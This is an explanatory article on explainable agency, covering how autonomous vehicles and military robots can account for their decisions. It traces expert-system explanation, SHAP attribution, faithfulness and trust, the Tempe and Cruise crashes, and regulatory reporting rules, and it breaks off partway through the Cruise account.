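# Explainable agency: how autonomous vehicles and military robots can account for their own decisions

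## What it means for an autonomous system to explain itself

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous system to give, on request, the reasons for its decisions and actions. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) coined the term in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* and illustrated it with three cases. A self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, and its passenger wants to know why. A computer-controlled ally in a game blocks a player's path, and the player wants to know its purpose. An autonomous military robot abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another, and its commander asks for a justification.

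All three people have seen the action but do not know the reason for it, so they cannot tell a sensible decision from a fault. The car may have turned to avoid a closed road or because it misread a sign, and the two look the same from the back seat. The stakes are much lower for the player, who loses a few seconds, than for the commander, who may have to decide whether to send the robot out again.

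### Agents, plans and the task of explaining

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions over time in an environment it senses. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) says it is increasingly important for an agent to have explicit reasons for preferring one choice to another, which it could explain if necessary. Whether an agent has such reasons depends largely on how it chooses.

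Some agents make a plan, a sequence or hierarchy of intended actions chosen to reach a goal. Others follow a policy, a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, make much the same distinction between deliberative agents, which keep a model of the world and predict the consequences of acting, and reactive agents, which respond to events one action at a time without needing such a model. Many systems combine the two. A robot might explore reactively to set waypoints and then plan its later movements between them. The difference matters for explanation because a planner generates alternatives before choosing and so has something to report, while a policy can go straight from a camera image to a steering angle without representing a reason in any form a person could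 read.

Langley and his co-authors had planning agents in mind. They assume an agent that searches through possible courses of action, carries out the plan it settles on, and adapts the plan when it needs to. Such an agent starts with a complex set of objectives, which take extended activity to achieve, and with background knowledge about the relevant objects, relations and activities. To count as explainable it must then produce

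- records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring its progress;
- summary reports of its mental and physical activities, in terms that people can follow;
- understandable answers to questions about particular choices and the reasons for them.

A later book, *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, still describes the subject by these products.

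The model case is a debriefing, in which a robot that has planned and carried out a military mission with little or no human contact summarizes what it did and answers a supervisor's questions. Langley and colleagues thought this far more difficult than explaining individual choices as they arise, as a recommender system might for a single film. They did not measure the difference, but the task makes it easy to believe. A recommender system still has the inputs when a user asks about a recommendation. A robot back from a six-hour mission may have made thousands of choices, and the answer to a question about one of them may depend on a belief that the robot has since revised. The robot must have stored the right information before anyone knew what the questions would be, and it must then select only the parts relevant to each question.

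### Four abilities and three parts

The 2017 definition requires four abilities of an explainable agent.

1. It can explain the choices it made in planning: which alternatives it considered, why it preferred one of them, and what it expected of each. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gives the example of a car that took a route because it had few lights and stop signs and was still reasonably short.
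2. It can report its actions at several levels of detail and connect them with the inferences, goals and plans behind them. A survey robot might first answer that it mapped the harbour and then, if pressed, that it slowed down on its fourth pass because the water was cloudy.
3. It can explain how events departed from the plan, how it adapted and why. On request it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or describe what it would have done in other circumstances. Langley's example is a car that swerved into another vehicle because it had no other way to avoid an unexpected jaywalker.
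4. It can put all this in human concepts, meaning beliefs, goals and familiar activities, whatever formalism it uses internally. "I waited because I thought the pedestrian was about to cross" would pass. A cost of 0.83 on branch 412 of a search tree would not.

These abilities depend on one another. An agent can explain a departure from its plan only if it knows what it had expected, so it must keep the expectations attached to each option after planning ends. Sado and colleagues describe a simulated agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), that does this. Its planner produces a series of actions and the conditions that should hold as the agent carries them out. A controller compares those conditions with what the agent observes. When they don't match, the controller reasons backwards to a hidden fact that would explain the mismatch, then forms a new goal that takes the fact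 into account. This explanation describes the world and is meant for the agent's own use. A supervisor would also want to hear it, along with the goal that the agent gave up.

Langley and his co-authors argued that an agent needs three parts to support the four abilities. The first is a notation for representing its own choices as well as roads, vehicles and manoeuvres. For each choice, the notation must cover the options that came up during search, the one the agent selected and the criteria it applied. They expected this to require both symbols, such as a goal to reach a bridge, and numbers, such as the value assigned to each route.

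The agent also needs an episodic memory, a store of its own experiences. This memory holds its decision record, which includes the states, actions and values it considered, the reasons for each selection, a trace of what it then did, and the anomalies that made it revise the plan. Langley and his co-authors compared such memories to the think-aloud protocols that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems. Unlike those people, the agent stores the protocol for a later report.

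Retrieval comes last. The agent has to interpret a question, at least in restricted natural language, use it to find the relevant part of the memory, and report what it finds in comprehensible terms. It may ask the person to clear up an ambiguity, and the person may ask it to elaborate. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey that sets out a research roadmap for explainable agency, adds a phase outside the agent called reception, which is what the human understands of the explanation.

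Much of the technology already existed in 2017, including planners, execution monitors, question-answering software and episodic memories. But Langley and his co-authors knew of no system with all four abilities. The closest were agents built for simulated combat by Johnson and by van Lent and colleagues, which answered questions about their missions but did not generate their own plans.

### Why replaying the reasoning was not enough

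Programs that account for their conclusions are much older than self-driving cars. Expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, did so in the 1970s. The best-known is MYCIN, which advised physicians on antimicrobial therapy. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it answered questions. MYCIN's builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic units, each with an English template, so that the program could translate its rules into readable sentences. During a consultation, MYCIN also built a "history tree". Each node held a goal, the question or rules used to pursue it, and the reason any rule had failed.

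In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (a gram-negative rod that is facultative, able to grow with or without oxygen) and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up to the next goal. The command HOW moves down to the evidence, which for the gram stain is something the physician typed in earlier.

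This is hard to fault as an account of the program's own steps, but Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argued that it left out something users wanted. A trace describes what the program did but cannot justify it. A cook can follow a recipe and bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Likewise, an expert system can perform well even when only its designers know the reasoning behind its rules.

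In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried out a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a therapeutic and a toxic dose, while Swartout answered their questions. The trials were informal, and he did not formally analyze them. When one participant asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could compute the right dose without storing that fact, so it could not have given it as a reason. Swartout's solution was to have another program write the advisor, working down from abstract goals and medical facts, and to keep a record of that process as a source of justifications.

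Swartout and Johanna Moore reviewed this first generation in 1993. They wrote that its systems explained a decision by paraphrasing the rules that had led to it, and they called for something better. They had already named the belief that such a paraphrase is enough the "recap as explanation" myth. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review, gives several reasons why paraphrases served users badly. They followed the if-then form of the rules and missed the strategy behind them, such as searching broadly for alternative diagnoses. Some rules existed only to make the program work and had no bearing on the user's question. The causal link between a symptom and a disease was sometimes missing because the builders had left it out of the rules.

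Swartout and Moore's Explainable Expert Systems project tried to supply what was missing. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris gives the example of a program that advises programmers on their style. A conventional version would contain only a rule to replace one Lisp command with another. The project's version derives the rule from general principles and keeps the derivation, so it can add that the new command is more general and makes the code easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers would dispute the advice. The rationale matters most to those programmers, since it gives them something to disagree with. The project also let users ask follow-up questions, because its researchers had found that templates could present an explanation in only one way.

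Explainable agency extends Swartout and Moore's call for explanation from single conclusions to activity over time, and it inherits the problem of explaining the designers' choices. Suppose a robot's planner penalises routes across open ground. The robot's episodic memory will show that the shortest route lost because of the penalty. It will not show whether the penalty is there because of enemy observation, soft soil or a careless default setting, unless the designers recorded the reason.

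### Faithfulness, trust and reliance

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) defines an explanation as a description that allows the user to understand what the agent relied on to produce its result. An explanation must therefore be accurate about the agent itself. This accuracy is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the action. For example, a car might report that it braked to give way to a cyclist. If a glitch in its speed controller actually caused the braking, the explanation is unfaithful, even though it is clear and plausible. If the car braked because it mistook a shadow for a cyclist, the explanation is faithful to the decision, even though there was no cyclist.

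Builders of expert systems called this property fidelity. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed it first among their requirements and concluded that a program must compose its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. If a programmer writes the explanations in advance, they may stop matching the program as soon as someone changes it. Langley takes a similar view of agents and rejects plausible rationalisations constructed after the event.

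Moore and Paris wanted fidelity because they thought users would not trust an explanation without it. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on what the system does or recommends. A person can have one without the other. A nervous passenger may let the car drive all the way home, and an operator who thinks highly of a robot may still check every report because the rules demand it. Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Designers should want calibrated trust, which is high where the system is dependable and low where it is not. If a car handles dry motorways well and snow badly, someone with calibrated trust in it would let it drive on a dry motorway and take over in snow.

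The 2017 paper opens with a stronger claim, that people will not trust autonomous agents until the agents can explain their decisions and the reasoning behind them. Swartout had written in 1983 that trust depends on both the quality of a system's results and a clear description of how it reached them, and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) still cites the need for trust in self-driving cars and medical systems as motivation. Langley and colleagues offer no experiment to support their claim, which is a premise of their proposal and needs testing.

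The claim that people must receive explanations from a system before they will trust it looks too strong if taken literally. People ride in lifts and board aircraft without any explanation from the control systems, presumably because these have a long record of safe operation. It is more plausible that explanations raise trust, but this is less comforting, since a persuasive explanation of a bad decision might raise trust as well. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports research in which explanations could convince users to adopt a system's recommendations, though the users were not necessarily satisfied with their decisions afterwards. For a builder, the most important claim would be that explanations help people match their trust to the system's reliability, which a study cannot establish by measuring only how much people trust the system.

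Langley and his co-authors proposed several measures. People could rate the agent's answers for suitability and clarity, and say how far they trust the agent. A more objective test would be to have people predict what the agent will do in future situations. A glib agent might do well on the ratings and on trust but would probably do worse on prediction, because a person with a false idea of the agent's reasons has a poor basis for forecasting its behaviour. There is some evidence that the measures diverge. Sado and colleagues cite experiments by Hase and Bansal in which users' opinions of an explanation did not match how helpful it was.

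Explanations also have uses that do not depend on trust. An investigator, for example, needs a faithful account of a collision whether or not people trust the car afterwards. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) lists several uses, including letting a person decide whether to accept a decision, checking that safety concerns are met, and debugging a system in situations nobody had considered. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* points out that certification may also require reporting, particularly after an accident or a near miss.

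## How explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "pedestrian" to part of an image. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) observed that most studies of explainable AI at the time dealt with trained models of this sort, and few with agents that pursue goals. A self-driving car contains classifiers, so methods for explaining classifiers should help to explain the car.

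A car is driving through a town at dusk. Its detector normally gives a patch of camera image a pedestrian score of about 0.10, but it gives one patch 0.92, and the car brakes hard. An engineer then runs a feature attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Of the 0.82 rise in the score, the method attributes 0.45 to the region showing the legs, 0.25 to the torso and 0.12 to the head.

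### Dividing a score among image regions

The three figures add up to 0.82, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.92. Researchers call methods that aim for this property additive. The best known is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In the engineer's case, the players are the image regions and the winnings are the rise in the score.

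SHAP starts from a base value, the score expected from the model when it has no information about the input. It then reveals the regions one at a time and measures how much each one changes the score. The change depends on the order. Suppose revealing the legs first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40. If the torso is already visible, the score starts at 0.30 and revealing the legs raises it to 0.76, a gain of 0.46. SHAP therefore averages each region's effect over every possible order, of which there are six for three regions.

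| Order of revealing | Gain from legs | Gain from torso | Gain from head |
|---|---|---|---|
| legs, torso, head | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| legs, head, torso | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| torso, legs, head | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| torso, head, legs | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| head, legs, torso | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| head, torso, legs | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The general formula for the contribution of region $i$ is

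$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ regions, $S$ is the set already visible when $i$ appears, and $v(S)$ is the score with only $S$ visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. For the legs, that share is 2/6 when nothing comes before them, 1/6 for the torso alone, 1/6 for the head alone and 2/6 for both.

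Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive way of dividing a model's output among its features meets three conditions. The features' contributions and the base value must sum to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution must not fall.

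The proof does not define what it means to hide a region. The detector cannot process an image with a hole in it, so the software has to fill the gap, perhaps with an average of the surrounding pixels or with pixels from other street scenes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the explanation depends on this choice. Their example is a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both numbers to 0, each gets half the credit. If it sets the first to 1 and the second to 0, the second gets all the credit. Neither division is an error, because each compares the same prediction with a different baseline.

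Attribution methods also disagree with one another on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, which is valid only under assumptions that users rarely state. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 regions because it needs the score for every combination of them, so practical versions estimate from a sample of combinations.

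### What the division leaves out

The passenger now asks why the car braked instead of swerving into the next lane. The three figures don't help answer this, even if the engineer chose a sensible baseline and the figures are sound. If the engineer put the same detector into a second car whose planner preferred to swerve, the image, the score and the attribution would be identical, but the second car would swerve.

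A full answer might be that the car considered moving left but a van was alongside, that it put the pedestrian's safety ahead of the passenger's comfort, and that it expected to stop two metres short of the pedestrian. It might add that the car would have moved over and braked gently if the left lane had been free. These are facts about the planner or the rest of the road, and the detector contains none of them. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) poses a similar puzzle. An autonomous vehicle is about to change lanes when another vehicle tries to merge from the left, and it makes an emergency stop. The question is why it did so when it could have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed on the expectation that the other driver would yield.

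The engineer could apply SHAP to the braking command instead of the pedestrian score, since the method works on any numerical output. That might usefully show that the van contributed to the braking. But it would still compare the actual scene with a baseline scene, when the passenger wanted to compare braking with swerving. It would also leave out the car's goal and what the car expected to happen. The engineer would get closer to the comparison the passenger wanted by attributing the difference between the values the car assigned to braking and swerving. This works only if the car computed and stored values for both options.

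Questions about an agent's priorities can be the hardest to answer from its inputs alone. Langley describes a person who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and mounting the pavement. The driver explains that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic laws. A list of everything the driver saw would not contain that reason. Langley uses the case to introduce justified agency, which means following a society's norms and explaining one's actions in terms of them.

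### Analysts and operators

The American defence research agency DARPA built this difference into its explainable AI programme by setting two challenge areas, data analytics and autonomy. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the project that distributes its software. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says the agency chose the areas to represent two kinds of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and two kinds of defence work, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report that five of the eleven development teams worked on data analytics alone, three on autonomy alone and three on both.

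An explanation of a classifier helps the user judge a particular output, whereas an explanation of an agent helps the user judge how well the agent performs. Gunning and Aha illustrate both cases. In their data analytics example, a system flags footage of two trucks being loaded, and an analyst wants to know why it picked that item before deciding whether to report it. In their autonomy example, an operator sends autonomous systems on a series of missions, then studies their behaviour in an after-action review to decide which tasks to delegate in future.

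An explanation of an agent's action may also need to cover a longer period. SHAP explains one prediction from one input, and its calculation uses nothing from before or after. An agent's action, however, may depend on a plan it made ten minutes ago and on what it expects to happen next. Langley predicted, but did not test, that people would find explanations of whole plans more familiar and easier to follow than explanations of single actions.

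A classifier usually chooses from a fixed list of labels, while an agent chooses among courses of action, most of which nobody listed in advance. A person may also ask about a course of action that the agent never considered. Langley notes that Johnson and van Lent's simulated combat agents linked their actions to objectives but could not explain why some activities were preferable to others.

*Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, edited by Silvia Tulli and David Aha, distinguishes explainable agency from interpretable machine learning, which typically gives a machine-learning expert insight into a learned model. Explainable agency uses a wider range of techniques and serves a wider range of people, including end users. According to the book, studies with human subjects are the best way for researchers to judge its explanations.

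These two differences come more from custom than from principle. DARPA wanted tests with human users in both areas, and Aha himself co-wrote the account of that programme. The programme's evaluation plan compared people working with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a conventional system that could not explain itself. It measured satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and appropriate trust, both for systems that sorted videos and for those that flew missions. Research on agents has not always met its own standard either. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on explainable agents and robots from the decade to 2018, and a considerable portion were purely conceptual, had no evaluation or dealt with relatively simple scenarios.

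### Explaining by beliefs and desires

People explain one another's behaviour by citing what a person believed, wanted and intended. For example, a woman crossed the road because she wanted coffee and thought the café was open. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports De Graaf and Malle's argument that people would expect the same kind of explanation from artificial agents, because they assign human-like traits to them. De Graaf and Malle later closely analysed how people explained robots' actions in their own words, and found that these explanations also drew on beliefs and desires.

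A larger study of driving, *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), had similar results. In it, 54 participants explained what a vehicle did in 14 scenarios, and 382 participants rated explanations. The raters judged explanations that gave a purpose ("to let the cyclist pass") significantly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened in other circumstances. The more purposeful an explanation seemed, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and no other measure predicted their ratings as well. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

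This gives builders good evidence about what form an explanation should take, but none about whether it is faithful. People, not a car's software, provided the explanations, so the ratings could not depend on whether a stated purpose had really produced the behaviour. If a car braked because of a sensor fault, an explanation that it was letting a cyclist pass would probably still score well.

The vocabulary is also risky because "I thought she was about to cross" credits the car with a thought. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) points out that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without believing that it has one. A chess player may say that the computer wants to trade queens and mean only that this is a good way to predict its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On one reading of Dennett,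 the prediction is the same whatever the player believes about the computer's mind. De Graaf and Malle did not set out to learn what their participants believed about the robots, and Datteri finds that few studies of human-robot interaction have examined this question.

When a car explains its braking by saying "I thought she was about to cross", whether the sentence matches anything in the software matters more for safety than whether cars have minds. The sentence is a fair translation if the car's planner stored a prediction that the pedestrian would step off the kerb. If the car had only a pedestrian score of 0.92 and a rule to brake for scores above 0.80, it made no such prediction. A passenger who believes the explanation may then assume that the car can tell a person waiting for a bus from a person about to cross.

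Some agents are built so that their internal states can be described in everyday mental terms. In belief-desire-intention architectures, programmers give the agent explicit data structures for its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has committed to. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, reports the argument that the beliefs and desires in these programs correspond directly to the ones people cite in explanations. Following Kaptein and colleagues, he also allows for explanations that cite emotions. Their example is someone who called the hospital because they feared low blood sugar. It is hard to see what in a car's log would correspond to fear. A sensible rule would be to use a mental word only where the designers can identify the stored data it refers to.

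The problem would remain even if the car's explanations contained no such words. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that when a robot does not explain itself, users make up a reason for its behavior, which may not reflect its internal state.

### Must the stated reason be the real one?

Langley argued in 2019 that only genuine insight into why an agent acted counts as an explanation. He rejected plausible post hoc rationalisations, reasons that are produced after a decision and played no part in it, even for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. He inferred that agents should decide in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate. In his view, many established AI methods qualify, but opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". This would rule out a car that steers by a neural network trained on millions of miles of driving, however sensible its explanations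 sound. DARPA was more permissive. Its autonomy teams worked on learned policies, and Gunning and Aha describe a Berkeley group that produced both post hoc and introspective explanations and planned to demonstrate its system in vehicle control.

One could reply to Langley that a car's explanations shouldn't be held to a higher standard than a person's. A driver who explains why she swerved is partly reconstructing what went through her mind, and people accept her account anyway. Langley grants that such reports are "seldom perfect", though he thinks they often give an important view of the decision.

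One reason to expect a more faithful account from a car than from a human driver is that engineers can log the options the car considered and rerun its decision with, for example, a van removed from the scene. Nobody can record and replay a driver's deliberation, so courts rely on her memory, which investigators check against skid marks and phone records. It would be odd to accept a guess from the car when the facts are available. Nor does the fallibility of human memory justify accepting a rationalisation in Langley's sense, because even a patchy memory can draw on the actual decision, while a rationalisation does not draw on it at all.

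The reply is a stronger objection to the next step, from the standard of explanation to the ban on learned policies. Brains are opaque too, and they also learn from a great deal of experience. If a driver's imperfect report can give real insight into a process that nobody can read directly, opacity alone cannot disqualify a neural network. The test should be whether some method can produce reports that depend on how the network actually decided. SHAP shows that an explanation calculated afterwards need not be a rationalisation, since its figures come from running the detector itself and have to sum to the detector's output. Langley's standard is a good one, but experiments are needed to find out whether a learned policy can meet it.

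### When a wrong label is the reason

Explaining an agent differs least from explaining a classifier when the agent acts on a classifier's mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the driving system recorded before the impact.

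| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
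| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never labelled her a pedestrian. The labels alone do not explain why the car kept going, because a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. The problem was in the part of the software that predicted where objects would go. It combined an object's previous positions with the typical goal for that kind of object, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Because her label kept changing, the system kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road, and it assumed she was either standing still or travelling along the left lane with the traffic.

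At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, it located her fully in the car's path and could no longer steer clear. The designers had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the permitted braking force could no longer prevent a collision. The designers had not allowed maximum braking just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

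An engineer could run SHAP on the detector at each change of label and perhaps learn which sensor readings turned "vehicle" into "other". That would belong in an explanation of the crash, but it would not reveal the rule that discarded her earlier positions. The planner's account would also be incomplete. It could accurately state that the planner did not brake at 2.5 seconds because it predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane. But that prediction was wrong, and an investigator would still need to know where it came from.

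The log also shows that the car was already slowing slightly 1.5 seconds before impact for a right turn at the next junction. Without the log, a witness might have taken this for a late reaction to the woman.

The crash had causes beyond the software. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

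Winikoff argues that when a system has several components, explaining each one separately is necessary but cannot be enough. He imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop for a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator questions the second claim and eventually finds that the car had prioritised avoiding the vehicles around it because its image module failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as human.

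To make such a conversation possible, he proposes giving each component an explainer suited to how it works and putting a single interface in front of them all. Answers must be divisible, so that the investigator can ask about one part. They must also include references to the components that supplied the planner's beliefs, so that if the planner acted on a belief from the vision system, questions about that belief go to the vision system's explainer. In the Tempe case, the questions would go from the planner to the path predictor and then to the detector, where feature attribution could finally be useful.

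This design has not been tested, and Winikoff lists problems it leaves open. Several components may share responsibility for one decision. A question about something the car did not do is harder to direct to the right component, because someone must first work out which one might have done it. Some explanations also have to come from outside the vehicle. The Tempe log shows that the system held off braking for a second, but the reason came from Uber, which told the NTSB it had feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

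## Finding out who needs explanations from a self-driving vehicle

The investigators of the Tempe crash could spend months working out why the car had not braked. Most people who want an explanation from a self-driving car have much less time, and some have no way to ask for one. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts them into three classes: people in or near the vehicle, people who build or repair it, and outsiders who examine it, such as regulators, insurers and accident investigators. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds car company executives. The table below lists the people whose needs differ most, including remote operators and courts. The times are approximate.

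| Who asks | Typical question | Time available | Answer that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why have we stopped here? | Seconds to minutes | A sentence giving the cause and what the car will do next |
| Supervising driver | Do I need to take over? | A few seconds | A warning that names the hazard and the action needed |
| Remote operator | What can't the car work out? | Seconds to a minute | Live video, the point in doubt, and what the car will do after each possible reply |
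| Pedestrian, cyclist or other driver | Has it seen me, and will it wait? | A second or two | A light or sign, or an obvious slowing down |
| Engineer | Which component went wrong, and would it do so again? | Days or weeks | Full logs and a way to rerun the decision with changes |
| Crash investigator | What did the car detect, predict and choose? | Months | A time-stamped record to check against other evidence |
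| Regulator | Does the whole fleet have this fault? | Days for a first report, months for an inquiry | The reason for the behaviour, the software version and a count of similar events |
| Court | Did someone breach a duty, and did the breach cause the harm? | Often years | Evidence about the decision and the design, which both sides can challenge |

Langley and colleagues defined explainable agency in terms of answers given on request. But a pedestrian at a crossing cannot ask the car anything, and a supervising driver with three seconds to take the wheel should not have to. The car must give these people information without being asked, so its designers have to guess in advance what they will want to know.

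Passengers can ask for an explanation, but they may prefer not to have to. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) recommends that a car explain itself unprompted when its driving might unsettle passengers and they can see no reason for it outside. The review also suggests that the car observe the people it is talking to. For example, if it takes control because the driver seems drowsy, it should tell the driver so. The review acknowledges that this would reduce occupants' privacy, since the car would be collecting sensitive information about them.

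A driverless car that cannot resolve a situation alone sends a question to a remote operator in a control centre. To answer well, the operator needs to know the reason for the question. For example, an operator deciding whether a parked lorry is blocking the lane should also know that the car will cross the centre line if the answer is yes.

Investigators have time to study an explanation, but they need one they can test. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes that cars store a history of explanations alongside their actions. Its example is a collision between an autonomous car and a human-driven one at a four-way junction without signals. There may be no witnesses, so the stored explanations would help investigators decide which car made the wrong decision. However, they would give only one side's account. The other car may have kept no comparable log,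 the explanation may be based on a sensor error, and the company holding the record may have to pay for the damage.

### What the law requires companies to hand over

Regulators, investigators and courts can compel an answer. The rules on automated vehicles mostly require data about what happened, with reasons provided later if an official asks for them.

The reasons that a vehicle is legally required to record can be narrow. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, was written by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver steering. Each car must have a data storage system that logs when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Some entries must include a reason from a short list in the regulation, such as the driver braking to override the system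 or unfastening a seat belt. These records help to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they would not explain why the system made a particular choice, such as steering left.

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, a UN Regulation, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force, though countries must still bring the global text into their own law. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs,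 a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on pass/fail tests than on companies' safety management, safety cases and monitoring of vehicles in service.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A safety case contains the manufacturer's reasons for trusting the system as a whole, but these would not explain why a particular vehicle braked on a particular evening. The recording and reporting duties concern events. The UN Regulation contains specifications for data recording, and draft guidance on both texts covers the occurrences that manufacturers must report once vehicles are in use.

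Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It allows the government to make companies collect and share data, and it makes withholding or falsifying safety information a crime. It also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. An inspector would naturally ask why a car acted as it did, but the Act does not require that the car be able to explain its decisions. In June 2025 the government said it would allow commercial pilot schemes from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

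The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to record data from the driving system and report safety-critical occurrences. This information also mainly covers what happened. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but it leaves vehicle safety almost entirely to vehicle law.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021, under a Standing General Order. Each report includes facts such as the severity of any injury and whether an airbag deployed, along with a short narrative. A report can quickly lead to an investigation, in which NHTSA can demand explanations, and fines for not answering can reach $27,874 per violation per day. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving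 company, reported on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child near a school, and NHTSA opened the investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) five days later.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had walked onto a San Francisco crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the taxi did from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

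The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. While she crossed its lane, it sped up by 8 mph because it predicted she would be clear before it arrived. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check whether the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. It could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Instead it hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

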